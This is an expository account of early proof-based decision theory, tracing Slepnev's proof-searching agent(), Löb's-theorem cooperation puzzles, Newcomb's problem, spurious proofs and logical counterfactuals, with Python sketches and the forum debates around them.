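So PA proves that A returns 1. If this proof fits within the limit N, A finds either it or an earlier proof of the same statement, and returns 1.

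### How large the limit must be

The argument requires the smaller limit, k, to be at least the length of the proof of B in steps 1 to 5. The larger limit, N, must be large enough for a proof of B plus what steps 3 and 7 add to it.

Dai asked whether the two could conflict. The proof of B mentions both k and N, so raising the limits makes that proof longer, possibly longer than k allows. Slepnev answered, roughly but correctly, that the proof's length depends on how many symbols it takes to specify k and N, not on how large they are. "3^^^^3" takes six characters, plus a short definition of the notation. Even a number without such a shorthand takes only about as many digits as its logarithm. So for a large enough N there is a suitable k, and A returns 1. If N is so small that no proof of R fits, A returns 0, and the readers who expected 0 are right about that program.

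Slepnev guessed that the proof would have a length of around 10,000. That is far less than 3^^^^3, but a blind search would still have to go through some 2^10,000 candidates to find it. One commenter roughly estimated that a home computer could search proofs up to a length of about 50, a worldwide network about 100, and a computer the size of the universe about 500. Slepnev suggested that a program could try clever shortcuts first and fall back on the blind search only if they failed. This would help only when a proof exists, since the program otherwise has to search all the way to the limit.

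Later work made the argument rigorous with bounded versions of Löb's theorem, but how large the limit must be is still uncertain. Levine lists this as an open problem, asking how many symbols the shortest proof of the theorem's conclusion can require when the premise has a proof with a given number of symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would give a specific number for a "large enough" limit.

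### Why the answer isn't 0

A similar argument does not show that A returns 0. Its step 2 would have to be "if PA proves that A returns 0, then A returns 0". A returns 0 only if it finds no proof that it returns 1, so proving this step in PA would require ruling out that PA proves both that A returns 0 and that A returns 1. That requires the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove.

A commenter objected that A's search is finite, so PA could show that no contradiction turns up within the limit by going through all the proofs. Slepnev agreed, but such a check is exponentially longer than the limit, and he would have been amazed if a much shorter one existed. So 0 and 1 look equally consistent from outside, but A's code treats them differently, acting on one if it finds a proof of it and falling back on the other if it doesn't.

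### Two different programs

In Slepnev's harder version of the puzzle, two programs, A and B, each have the source code of both. Each returns 1 if it finds a proof that A and B return the same value, and 0 otherwise. Slepnev was formalizing a strategy Yudkowsky had proposed for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where 1 means cooperating and 0 means defecting.

The solution is similar, but R is now the statement "A and B return the same value". If R has a proof within both programs' limits, both programs find it and return 1, so R is true. PA can prove this implication from the two programs' texts, which gives step 2. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so both programs cooperate. They can be written in different languages and have different limits, and a stray comment no longer matters.

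Now suppose A plays against a program that always returns 0, which the commenters called Defection Rock. A would return 1 only if it found a proof that it returns the same value as the rock. But if A returned 1, that statement would be false, and PA proves no false statements of this kind. So A returns 0 and avoids being exploited.

But then A and the rock do return the same value, which is the statement A was trying to prove. One reader thought this made the program inconsistent. If the argument above is a short proof, why doesn't A find it and return 1?

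Slepnev answered that A can't use the argument, because it relies on everything A's proof checker accepts being true, and PA can't prove that about itself. PA does have a proof that A returns 0, which retraces A's run, but it has to cover the entire failed search and is too long for A to reach. A reader can therefore establish in three sentences what A returns, even though A can't do so with its complete text and an astronomical number of steps. Several commenters who had trouble with the post wrongly inferred "A can prove that it returns this" from "it is true that A returns this".

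Nesov suggested in the comments how to turn the puzzle into a general method for choosing. A lists all the pairs of moves, starting with the pair that is best for A. For each pair, it searches for a proof that this pair will be the outcome, and if it finds one, it makes its own move from that pair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A would first look for a proof that it defects and the other program cooperates, and then for a proof that both cooperate.

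A reader noticed a problem with this order. A reaches the second search only if the first fails. To prove "if mutual cooperation is provable, then A cooperates", PA would first have to prove that the first search finds nothing, and such statements tend to have no short proofs. The commenters suggested giving the first search a much lower limit, so that a proof of its failure would fit within the limit of the second. The commenter who raised the point about short proofs thought the second limit might have to be exponentially larger than the first.

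The programs in these schemes all search for proofs of what they and their opponents will actually do, whereas Slepnev's agent(), which he posted the following month, searches for proofs of what each action would imply.

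## August 2010: the algorithm, step by step

Near the top of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev claimed priority only for the specific formalization, because he was anxious not to offend anyone. That formalization builds on Nesov's idea of "ambient control", which builds on Dai's UDT, which builds on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

Nesov set out ambient control a month later in *Controlling Constant Programs*. An agent affects a program wherever the program's result depends on what the agent returns, even where the agent's code doesn't appear. Nesov called this control "ambient" because it can come from anywhere in the program. Dai and Nesov had worked out what an agent should look for, and Slepnev supplied a program that looks for it.

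### The program

Slepnev described the algorithm in two sentences of English. Spelled out in Python, with the helper functions still to be written, it looks like this:

```
def agent():
    me = own_text()
    world = utility_text(me)
    best_a, best_u = DEFAULT, None
    for text in all_texts(LIMIT):
        found = theorem(text, me, world)
        if found is not None:
            a, u = found
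            if best_u is None or u > best_u:
                best_a, best_u = a, u
    return best_a
```

The first two lines of the body reconstruct the agent's source code by quining and then insert it into the stored text of utility(). all_texts(LIMIT) produces every string of symbols up to the proof limit, including meaningless ones.

All the logic is in theorem(). It checks line by line whether a text is a valid PA proof. If so, it checks whether the last line is an action-utility theorem, which states that if the program with text me returns a, then the program with text world returns u. It also checks that a is an allowed action. If the text passes, theorem() returns the pair (a, u), and otherwise it returns None.

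The check for allowed actions keeps the agent from returning a number, such as 7, that isn't a move in Newcomb's problem. The Newcomb program tests only whether agent() returned 2, so PA also proves "agent() = 7 implies utility() = 1000000". Without the check, the agent might return 7 and earn the million.

Nothing in the loop refers to boxes or predictors, so a designer can give the agent another problem by changing only the text of utility() and the list of allowed actions.

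### Newcomb's problem

Here again is the program for Newcomb's problem, where 1 means taking only the second box and 2 means taking both:

```
def utility():
    first = 1000
    second = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return second + (first if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The theorem for action 2 has a short proof:

1. Suppose agent() = 2.
2. Then the test in the line that sets second succeeds, so second = 0.
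3. The last line calls the same program, which returns the same number, so the test there succeeds too.
4. So utility() returns 0 + 1000 = 1000.
5. Therefore agent() = 2 implies utility() = 1000.

The proof for action 1 has the same form. Suppose agent() = 1. Since 1 is not 2, both tests fail, so second = 1000000 and the last line adds nothing. Therefore agent() = 1 implies utility() = 1000000.

Step 3 uses the fact that a program without inputs, sensors or random numbers has at most one output. Neither proof uses anything specific to agent(). The two theorems contain the text of agent() to specify which program they are about, but the proofs treat it as a name. If agent() were completely rewritten, the same proofs would work with the new text in place of the old. Slepnev did rewrite it in December 2011, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, and he could again derive both theorems from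 the code of the universe program alone.

Most of the texts the agent searches are gibberish, and theorem() rejects them at the first line. A few are valid proofs of something irrelevant, such as 2 + 2 = 4. Suppose the first useful text is a proof of the theorem for action 2. The agent then stores action 2 with a utility of 1,000. Later it finds a proof of the theorem for action 1, which has a utility of 1,000,000, so it replaces action 2 with action 1. The search continues up to the limit and finds many more proofs of the same two theorems, because adding idle lines to a proof produces another valid proof. None of them gives a utility above 1,000,000, so agent() returns 1 and utility() returns 1,000,000.

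If the proof for action 1 had come first, the theorem for action 2 would not have replaced it. The order matters only when two actions tie, and then the code above keeps the one it found first. The trace assumes that the search finds no other action-utility theorems, such as one that gives action 2 a utility of five million. Slepnev argued that it can't find any, and his argument also explains why the theorem the agent acts on is true.

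### Does it finish, and what if it finds nothing?

Slepnev's agent() reads the text of utility() without running it. The calls all go in one direction: utility() runs agent(), agent() runs the proof checker, and the proof checker runs neither of them. Checking a text always takes a finite time, so the search reaches the proof limit and ends. A reader worried that two copies of agent() in a Prisoner's Dilemma would never finish, because each would have to work out what the other will do. That would be true if agent() ran utility() to see the result, as the reader had assumed. In Newcomb's problem, the entire search happens twice, once for each call to agent(), with the same result.

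The reader then asked what happens if the search finds no theorem of the right form. Slepnev, whose post hadn't covered this case, suggested returning a random action or just zero. A fixed output is safer, because the proofs rely on the two calls in Newcomb's problem returning the same number, and random outputs could differ. DEFAULT in the code above is this fixed output. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein give a version of the algorithm that falls back on the alphabetically first action.

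If the search finds a theorem for one action and none for another, the agent can't choose the action without a theorem, however good it is. Suppose the shortest proof for action 1 has 900 symbols, the shortest for action 2 has 700, and the limit is 800. The agent finds only the theorem that action 2 yields 1,000, so it takes both boxes.

Slepnev's 2011 version requires a theorem for every action. If one is missing, the agent's instructions are to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". A commenter proposed treating an action without a theorem as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but was uncomfortable calling the agent optimal in a universe where some actions have no provable utility.

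### The limit and the cost

By then Slepnev was also dissatisfied with the proof limit, which he called a "magic constant" that a designer can't derive from the universe program alone. For any limit, someone can write a utility() whose action-utility theorems have only longer proofs, for instance by having it obtain the million through a long and irregular calculation. But an agent without a limit has to stop at some theorem, and it may stop too early, at a misleading one. The 2011 version replaces the search with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers at once whether PA proves a given statement. One of its inventors recalled in a comment under *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* that they had devised it mostly to get rid of the arbitrary limit.

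A real search takes a lot of computation. If the proof language has two symbols, there are 2ⁿ texts of length n, so making the texts one symbol longer doubles the number to check. A machine that checked a billion texts per second would need about 13 days to check all the texts of length 50 and more than 36 years for length 60.

The informal estimates under *AI cooperation in practice* were that the proof in the July puzzle would take about 10,000 symbols, and that a home computer could feasibly search only proofs of up to about 50. The Newcomb proofs are much simpler because they don't involve Löb's theorem. But the code of utility() alone has more than 120 characters, so with a limit of 50 the agent couldn't even write down the theorems it needs to prove.

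Slepnev wrote in his post that programmers could already implement the algorithm in any ordinary programming language. They could write it and start it, but one reader was sure that it was too slow even for Newcomb's problem, and Slepnev readily agreed that it was "all completely impractical".

He suggested that a more realistic agent might be a "listener", which accepts proofs from outside, for example by reading books on game theory, instead of searching for them. This would save nearly all the work, because checking a proof is far quicker than finding one. Nobody could fool such an agent with an invalid proof, but someone could still mislead it by withholding valid ones. If it were given only the proof about action 2, it would take both boxes.

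### Why not just try each action?

One commenter wondered whether the proofs were necessary, since utility() uses only the number that agent() returns. The commenter proposed the replacement trick instead, saying the agent could "just ask world what's the best it can get, then do that". When Slepnev hinted at a difficulty, the commenter offered a more careful version, in which the agent writes a tiny program that always returns 1, runs utility() with that program in place of agent(), and repeats this for every other action.

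The commenter admitted that running utility() might sometimes take longer than proving what it returns, but thought such cases were contrived. One example is a utility() that counts to 10¹⁰⁰ before returning 5. No computer will ever finish running it, but a fairly short proof by induction shows that it returns 5. Still, few people would accept an exponential search just to handle such cases.

The better reply, which the commenter had partly anticipated, is that it may not be obvious to the agent how utility() depends on its own output. One example is Nesov's variant with agent2(), where the replacement trick leads the agent to take both boxes.

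Proof search works for this variant if it can first prove the lemma agent2() = agent(). If agent() = 1, then agent2() = 1 by the lemma, so the second box holds 1,000,000 and utility() returns 1,000,000. If agent() = 2, then agent2() = 2, so the second box is empty and utility() returns 1,000. These are the same two theorems as before, so the agent again takes only the second box.

This time the agent has to use its own source code, because the lemma is about what two pieces of code compute. How hard the lemma is to prove depends on the predictor. If agent2() is a copy of agent() with different variable names, a proof can match the two programs step by step without working out what either returns.

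At the other extreme, the predictor could be the single line "return 2". PA then easily proves that action 1 leads to 0 and action 2 leads to 1,000, so the agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000. The prediction is correct, but the agent has no short proof connecting it with its own output, and it chooses as if there were no connection. If the line were "return 1", the agent would still take both boxes and would get 1,001,000.

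Nesov thought that marking the dependence in the problem statement could do harm. He described a third variant, world3(action), which receives the agent's choice as a parameter but still gets the prediction from agent2(). Because the parameter is so prominent, people may be tempted to treat it as the only thing the agent controls, although the prediction matters just as much. He called this "explicit dependence bias". To avoid it, he would replace world3(action) with world3(agent()), a program that takes no input, and have the agent find all the dependencies from scratch.

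Later accounts give much the same reason for searching for proofs. Soares and Fallenstein say that the agent doesn't have to locate itself in its environment, because any proof of what follows from its output does so implicitly. The search in effect finds the agent's copies. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, concedes that in a problem where only the chosen action matters, one could just as well prove what would happen if a simple policy replaced the agent. He studied the more complicated statements to understand agents that can recognize other copies of themselves by deduction.

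The commenter was right about problems in which every dependence is visible as a call. But Slepnev also wanted to show that a program with perfect knowledge of itself can still consider what its other actions would lead to. The simpler method of trying each action doesn't show this, because it never uses the agent's knowledge of itself.

### Which problems it covers

The same commenter asked what would happen if the payoff depended on how long the agent spends thinking. Slepnev replied that his solution works only if utility() depends on nothing about agent() except the number it returns. If utility() can inspect the agent's code or count its processor cycles, it can penalize this agent specifically, and then no agent does well with every utility(). For example, one utility() could pay a million to any program whose text contains the word "proof" and nothing to the rest, and another could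 do the reverse. No program can succeed at both, whatever it returns.

The commenter compared an allowed utility() to someone who reads the number the agent has written on a sheet of paper without analysing the handwriting.

Slepnev called such problems "fair". He counted Newcomb's problem among them because the predictor responds only to the action, not to the reasoning that came before it. Benson-Tilsen calls them "behavioral" and defines a behavioral problem as one in which any two agents that take the same action receive the same payoff.

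A Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies can be put in this form. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each player 1, and players who choose differently get 3 and 0. The function utility() calls agent() once for each player, and both calls return the same number, so the players can't choose differently. PA proves that cooperating leads to 2 and that defecting leads to 1, so the agent cooperates.

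If the two players have even slightly different payoffs, this no longer works, and Slepnev thought they were "back to square one". Each player has its own utility() to maximize, so neither can treat the other as a copy. To prove that the other player will cooperate, an agent would have to show that the other's search finds no theorem that gives defection a higher utility. That amounts to proving that the proof system is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency. Slepnev warns in the post that an agent that tries to reason about a different agent as it reasons about itself "will fail miserably".

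Slepnev listed several other unsolved problems that November in the comments under *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), which he posted under his forum name, cousin_it. One is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent to the end, so it has to reason about the agent's code. Two agents that would both take only the second box may then get different predictions if one's code is easier to reason about. The payoff depends on how the agent computes its answer, so the problem falls outside the class as Benson-Tilsen defines it.

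Another problem on the list shows that the agent can fail to choose the better action even when the payoff depends only on the action. Action A pays $5 and action B pays $10, and each pays $1 more if anyone ever proves that PA is inconsistent. A formula can define this payoff, but no program can compute it by waiting for such a proof, because the wait never ends if PA is consistent. B is plainly better, but to prove that B leads to exactly $10, the agent would have to prove that PA is consistent. It therefore finds no theorem with a definite u for either action, and returns its default.

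Nesov answered by letting the agent use weaker theorems. It can prove that A leads to 5 or 6 and that B leads to 10 or 11, which is enough to choose B. A commenter then changed the payoffs so that A earns $5, plus $6 if someone ever proves that P ≠ NP (a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation, which most experts believe), and B earns $10, plus $5 if someone ever proves the opposite. Now A leads to 5 or 11, and B leads to 10 or 15. The commenter thought A was probably the better choice, but the ranges overlap, so the agent can't reach that conclusion without estimating how likely each proof is.

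## August 2010: why the theorem the agent acts on comes out true

If agent() returns 1 in Newcomb's problem, then "agent() = 2 implies utility() = 5000000" is true because its premise is false. An agent that found a proof of it would take both boxes to get a payoff that doesn't exist. Slepnev argued in one paragraph of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* that this can't happen. He called the reason "very weird" and suggested reading the paragraph more than once.

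### The agent makes the premise true

Suppose the search has ended and the highest utility it found is u, in the theorem "agent() = a implies utility() = u". The agent then returns a, which makes the premise true. The implication is also true, because PA proves only true statements. Therefore utility() = u.

When the agent acts on the theorem, it makes the premise of a true implication true, so it gets exactly the utility it found. This holds whether PA's proof follows the code of utility() line by line or exploits a contradiction.

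If the search found a proof that an action yields 5,000,000, the highest utility found would be at least 5,000,000, and utility() would have to return at least that much. Its code can return only 1,000 or 1,000,000, so no such proof exists within the limit.

### A proof for two actions

Let T1 be the theorem "agent() = 1 implies utility() = 1000000" and T2 the theorem "agent() = 2 implies utility() = 1000". Assume that PA is sound and that T1 has a proof within the limit.

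1. The search finds T1, so the highest utility it finds, u, is at least 1,000,000.
2. Let a be the action in the theorem that gave u. The agent returns a, so "agent() = a" is true.
3. The theorem is true too, so utility() = u, which is at least 1,000,000.
4. If a were 2, utility() would return only 1,000, because T2 is true. So a is 1.
5. By T1, utility() returns 1,000,000.

The same steps work for any two actions with different utilities, as long as the search finds the theorem for the better action, even if it doesn't find T2.

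A commenter who spelled out the argument under Slepnev's post aimed for a stronger conclusion, that T1 and T2 are the *only* action-utility theorems the agent finds. In that case the agent not only takes the right action but also compares the same two payoffs that a person looking at the code would compare. Slepnev's remark about contradictions is relevant here, since an agent that derived a contradiction from one of its premises would "imagine" that it could get any utility at all.

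The commenter left out proof lengths, but they matter here. Let N be the proof limit, and suppose that T1 and T2 have proofs of at most L symbols. Let c be a small number of symbols that is enough for a few routine steps.

1. Suppose PA can refute action 2, meaning that it proves "agent() ≠ 2", in r symbols.
2. A few more lines give "agent() = 2 implies utility() = 1000000000", since a false premise implies anything. This proof has at most r + c symbols.
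3. If it fits within N, the search finds it, and utility() must return at least a billion. It never does, so PA has no refutation of action 2 with N − c symbols or fewer. The same goes for action 1.
4. Now suppose the search finds a second utility for action 2, such as "agent() = 2 implies utility() = 0", with a proof of s symbols. Together with T2, this means that utility() would return both 0 and 1,000 if agent() returned 2. So PA can refute action 2 in at most s + L + c symbols.
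5. By step 3, that refutation must have more than N − c symbols. So s is greater than N − L − 2c.

The search can therefore find stray theorems only just before the limit. Even those can't change the choice, because the first proof holds whatever theorems the search finds.

### What happens without each assumption

The argument depends on the proof checker being sound. If someone adds the false axiom "utility() = 5000000" to the checker, the search finds a utility of five million for both actions, and the agent returns whichever action it found first, which may be 2.

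For this program, PA only has to be consistent, not sound, for the theorem to be true. Both agent() and utility() halt, so PA can prove what they return by working through their runs step by step, though the proof may be astronomically long. If PA also proved a false statement about their outputs, it would be inconsistent. The agent would choose the right box even if it used PA with the added axiom "some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1", which is consistent but unsound. The later agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* does need soundness, because PA can't in general confirm an oracle's answer that no proof exists. Slepnev had written "inconsistent" at that point in his argument and changed it to "unsound" when a reader objected.

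Both theorems need proofs that fit within the limit. If the proof of T1 is too long, the agent may find only T2 and take both boxes. If only the proof of T2 is too long, the agent still chooses correctly, but step 4 of the second argument then has no theorem to contradict a spurious utility for action 2.

In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Nesov (2012) worked out how high the limit on proof length must be for a related agent. If a stray theorem has a proof no longer than the intended ones, the resulting refutation is a few steps longer than 2L, so a limit slightly above 2L excludes all such theorems. With L = 900 and c = 50, for example, a limit of 1,900 is enough. With a limit of 1,000, the search still finds T1 and T2, but the argument no longer excludes any stray theorems.

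Slepnev's agent accepts any number as a utility, so the argument can use a billion, which is more than either action really yields. Suppose the agent accepted only 1,000 and 1,000,000. Refuting action 2 would then let it prove a utility of at most 1,000,000 for that action, which ties with the utility in T1. If the search found T1 first, the agent would keep action 1, and no false statement would follow. The agent could know that it won't take both boxes and still make the right choice.

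This affects a claim in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) about its version of the algorithm, which goes through a list of outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that PA proves leads to the outcome being checked. A policy is a mapping from observations to actions, or just an action if there are no observations. Soares and Fallenstein argue that PA can't prove of any policy that the algorithm won't select it, because the algorithm would then return that policy. This is slightly too strong. If the list of outcomes starts with 1,000,000 and the list of policies starts with action 1, the first check succeeds. PA can easily prove that it does, and therefore that the algorithm doesn't return 2. Their claim holds if the list of outcomes starts with one that no policy can achieve.

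The proofs also rely on the agent comparing everything it finds. Nesov imagined a contrived proof system that lists "agent() = 1 implies utility() = 0" and T2 before anything else. An agent that stopped there would take both boxes and get 1,000, without PA having proved anything false. Slepnev's 2010 agent keeps searching and finds T1. His later post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) showed how an agent that acts on a single selected proof can get 5 when it could have had 10.

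### Why the agent can't predict its own choice

The five-step proof shows that agent() returns 1. If the agent could find a proof of this and still had room to extend it slightly, it would infer that it doesn't return 2, prove that action 2 yields a utility of a billion, and take both boxes. A commenter under *Controlling Constant Programs* made the general point that an agent that proves it will take an action, and has room to extend the proof a bit further, does not take that action.

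One reader of Slepnev's post followed the argument but couldn't see why the agent couldn't follow it too and conclude that it will return 1. The agent has T1 and T2, and T1 has the higher utility. The reader then realized that the agent would also have to know that its search won't find a higher utility for action 2. That follows if PA is consistent, but PA can't prove its own consistency.

Since the search is finite, a weaker fact might be enough. For any particular number n, PA can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction shorter than n. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, recounts that Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that the length of these proofs is at least n^ε for some ε greater than 0, and asked whether a polynomial length was enough. It is, so the length grows no faster than some fixed power of n. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) credits Pudlák with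 this result. In July, Slepnev had said that such a short check would amaze him.

Still, this shortcut doesn't let the agent predict itself. Step 3 of the second argument excludes every refutation of action 2 with N − c symbols or fewer, including any that uses the shortcut. Raising the limit doesn't help, because that creates a different agent, and the same argument applies to its new limit.

As with the July programs, PA has a proof of what agent() returns, but it is far longer than the limit. Nesov concluded that the most one can hope for is that the agent doesn't find such a proof before it decides.

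Readers of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* argued at length in the comments about the distinction between proving something about the agent and the agent proving it. One objected that any formal system that could carry out the correctness proof must be unsound, because it would prove that the agent returns 1, and so doesn't return 2, and the agent would then return 2. This objection would hold if the agent searched for proofs in that same system. But the agent can search in PA while the person analyzing it works in a stronger theory, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If the agent used ZFC, the analysis would need an assumption that goes beyond ZFC.

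### "I maximize utility" as an axiom

One commenter on the 2010 post tried to put the whole set-up into logic and give the agent an axiom about its own goal. Write A for the action and U for the utility. With the actions numbered as above, the axioms were:

- (Ax1) A = 1 or A = 2.
- (Ax2) Either A = 1 and U = 1,000,000, or A = 2 and U = 1,000.
- (Ax3) For any actions a and b and utilities u and v, if (A = a implies U = u) and (A = b implies U = v) and u > v, then A ≠ b.

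Ax3 is supposed to express that the agent maximizes utility. The decision is then a short deduction in which Ax2 yields T1 and T2, Ax3 yields A ≠ 2, and Ax1 yields A = 1. The commenter thought it was clear that no contradiction arises, because the system never proves A = 2, only the implication that has A = 2 as its premise.

But the deduction doesn't have to stop there:

1. A = 1, so A ≠ 2.
2. So A = 2 implies U = 1,000,000,000, because the premise is false.
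3. By Ax2, A = 1 implies U = 1,000,000.
4. A billion is more than a million, so by Ax3, A ≠ 1.

The critic who found this contradiction first tried a utility of 0 for the rejected action, and the commenter correctly replied that this only confirms the rejection. To produce the contradiction, the made-up utility has to be higher than the real one.

The same contradiction doesn't arise in PA, even though PA can represent the agent's code and that code maximizes something. Ax3 applies to every *true* implication, while the code acts only on implications that it *proves* within the limit. From the code, PA can prove that the agent returns 1 if the search finds T1 and finds no utility that high for action 2, but it can't prove within the limit that the second condition holds.

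The commenter saw no reason why an agent shouldn't know that it is a utility maximizer. The critic answered that the agent can know this but can't use it to work out how the outcome depends on its decision. The rule for choosing belongs in the program, outside the theory in which the program searches for proofs.

The commenter then considered having Ax3 rule out a *final* action distinct from A, but saw that utility() ought to depend on the final action, which brings the problem back. A third version looked more promising because its axioms covered all possible agents. Any agent that decides on 1 receives 1,000,000, any agent that decides on 2 receives 1,000, and the decision is whatever the best-paid agent decides. This seems to avoid the contradiction, since no agent has to do something it doesn't do. But these axioms state what each kind of agent receives, whereas Slepnev's agent has to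 work that out from the text of a single utility() with a single agent() in it.

### The action not taken

The proofs show that utility() returns the value T1 gives, but they don't show anything similar about T2. Once agent() has returned 1, T2 is true, but so is "agent() = 2 implies utility() = 0", because "agent() = 2" is false.

Benja Fallenstein called this a "subtlety" in a comment on the post. Suppose the agent finds a utility of 5 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. The argument shows that it returns 2 and gets 1,000. It doesn't show that the agent would have got 5 by returning 1, and Fallenstein thought that this claim had no clear meaning except that the search finds the theorem. He didn't think this was a problem for Slepnev's agent, since he doubted that anyone could write a utility() for which it would intuitively fail to optimize, unless the proofs were too long. (He did think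 it was a problem for an agent that relies on probabilities instead of proofs.)

In the simplest version of Newcomb's problem, the proof of T2 works whatever code agent() contains. So if a designer replaced agent() with a program that returns 2, utility() would return 1,000.

That defence fails in Nesov's variant, where a separate program, agent2(), makes the prediction. There the agent proves T2 using the lemma that agent2() and agent() return the same number, and that lemma depends on the agent's code. Suppose both return 1, and a designer then replaces agent() with "return 2" but leaves agent2() alone. The second box is still full, so utility() returns 1,001,000, not 1,000. A two-boxer would say that the agent could have had this amount. The truth of T2 doesn't refute the two-boxer, because "agent() = 2 implies utility() = 1001000" is also true. Slepnev's agent uses the 1,000 figure because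 it can prove it, but that doesn't settle which figure correctly answers "what would have happened?"

Fallenstein gave a reason to be dissatisfied with the two-boxer's method. He had once thought of decisions in terms of physics. You take the state of the world at the moment of choice, replace yourself with a version that does X, and apply the laws of nature to see what happens. That gives a definite answer for every X. But if you are playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, the replacement leaves the copy unchanged, so defecting looks better whatever the copy does. To get cooperation, you have to ask what would happen if the *computation* had a different result. It isn't obvious what that means, and he saw Slepnev's post as an answer.

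Another commenter thought the physical kind of "could" was still needed, and wanted logical counterfactuals to supplement physical ones rather than replace them. He pointed out that people know, without any contradictory premises, that heating a gas in a sealed container would raise the pressure. When Slepnev asked what arguments he had besides intuition, he replied that people usually lack their own source code and the means to prove exact utilities, so they will have to keep using physical counterfactuals. This seems right, though it doesn't settle what to do against an exact copy.

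Slepnev claimed to explain only counterfactuals about oneself. When a reader asked whether the statement "our universe could have a green sky" was now meaningless, he answered that the post gives a way to apply "could" to oneself, and that someone might find another way to apply it to the rest of the world.

An example from Soares and Fallenstein shows why the restriction matters. A program can return High, Med or Low, which lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, but its code is just "return Low". PA easily proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is worth 3. Their algorithm may therefore recommend Med as the best policy for this program. When an agent evaluates its own actions, it follows the recommendation and makes the premise true, so a sound theory can't contain the misleading proof. But this program returns Low whatever the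 algorithm recommends, so the premise stays false. Soares and Fallenstein wonder how complex a program has to be before it makes sense to ask what it could have done, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

### Unequal payoffs

The agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only because both players have the same payoffs. Each player searches for theorems about its own payoff, so if a lone defector gets 3 as the first player but 4 as the second, a proof can no longer match the two searches line by line.

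Fallenstein expected the method from the July puzzle to work here. He argued roughly as follows:

1. Suppose there is a short proof that the first player cooperates if and only if the second does.
2. Then slightly longer proofs show each player that cooperating leads to the payoff for mutual cooperation, and defecting to the lower payoff for mutual defection.
3. So both players cooperate.
4. So if the statement in step 1 has a short proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem (in its bounded form), it has a proof, and both players cooperate.

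Slepnev replied that the argument fails at step 3. The step is correct when viewed from outside PA, but Löb's theorem requires PA to prove it. PA would then have to show that it has no theorem such as "if I defect, I get 42", which again requires proving its own consistency. Fallenstein agreed, and noted that the July programs cooperate if a certain proof exists, so producing that proof is enough to show that they cooperate. A maximizer's action also depends on there being no proof of a better outcome.

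The argument from soundness still holds in such games, so any theorem a player acts on will be true. But the players can't count on finding one. Slepnev proved only that this way of getting suitable theorems fails, not that such theorems are impossible.

Nesov suggested a program that cooperates as soon as it proves that cooperating gives X and defecting gives Y, with X greater than Y. It only needs such a proof to exist, so the July method might work again. Slepnev thought it would probably work but didn't count it as maximizing utility, because the program treats the two moves differently. It cooperates if it proves that cooperating is better, and otherwise it defects. Fallenstein answered that it would still defect whenever it could prove that defecting was better, since a consistent theory couldn't also prove the opposite.

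He proposed extending the idea to other games with two moves per player. Each player would have a safe default move and switch only if it could prove that the other move was better. He later gave up on this because the best outcome for both players might require one to keep its default and the other to switch, and he couldn't show that the programs would ever reach that outcome.

Slepnev had a more general reason to doubt that any such repair would succeed. If a utility maximizer could play every game well against itself, its results would define a "fair" outcome for every game. Game theorists have long looked for a unique solution to bargaining problems in which the players can't transfer utility to each other, and from their literature he concluded that one very probably doesn't exist.

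He illustrated the difficulty with a game in which two players each name a whole number. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount it named, and otherwise both get nothing. Two copies of a sensible program should each name 5. But against the program "return 9", a utility maximizer names 1, since anything higher gets it nothing. So whoever submits "return 9" gets 9 instead of 5, and the sensible program isn't the best reply to itself. Soares and Fallenstein retell this with a human player who barely understands the algorithm but has heard that it is a powerful predictor. The human writes down 9, and the algorithm predicts this and writes down 1.

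Fallenstein wasn't convinced that naming 1 was a mistake. If the other side chose 9 because of how the agent would respond, the agent's decision influences that choice, and the agent should take this into account. If it chose 9 for reasons unrelated to the agent, holding out for 5 gains nothing. He admitted he couldn't formalize this argument. Sixteen months later, someone working on the problem wrote under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that they had "no foothold at all" on games with unequal payoffs.

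## 2011 to 2015: valid proofs that lead to the wrong action

The 2010 agent gathers every action-utility theorem it can find within its limit before it chooses. This is slow, so a designer might prefer an agent that acts on a single proof that some action is best, perhaps one that somebody else found. In March 2012 Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, showed that such an agent can be led to the worse of two actions even if it checks that the proof is valid.

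Fallenstein had been the first to point out that proofs of this kind were a problem for UDT. Nesov and another forum member, orthonormal, had asked for a concrete case.

### A choice between 5 and 10

The decision could hardly be easier. Action 1 pays 5 and every other action pays 10:

```
def utility():
    return 5 if agent(Q()) == 1 else 10

def agent(proof):
    a = recommended_action(proof)
    return a if a is not None else own_choice()
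```

(The names of the helper functions are new here.) Unlike the 2010 agent, this one takes an input, a text that should be a proof. The function recommended_action() checks whether the text is a valid proof of a statement of the form

agent(Q()) = a implies utility() = u, and agent(Q()) ≠ a implies utility() ≤ u

for particular numbers a and u. This amounts to the claim that action a pays u and nothing else pays more. If the proof is valid, the agent returns a. Otherwise it tackles the problem by some method of its own, which the example leaves open.

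The program Q computes the proof, so the theorem only has to quote Q, which is short. In a simpler version, utility() would call agent(P) for some fixed text P. The theorem would then be about agent(P), so P would have to contain a complete copy of itself along with the rest of the proof, which is impossible.

Q goes through all texts in order until it finds a valid proof of one particular statement, X:

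agent(Q()) = 1 implies utility() = 5, and agent(Q()) ≠ 1 implies utility() ≤ 5.

X contains the text of Q, and Q contains the text of X so that it can recognize a proof of X. Quining makes this circular reference possible, as it did for agent() and utility().

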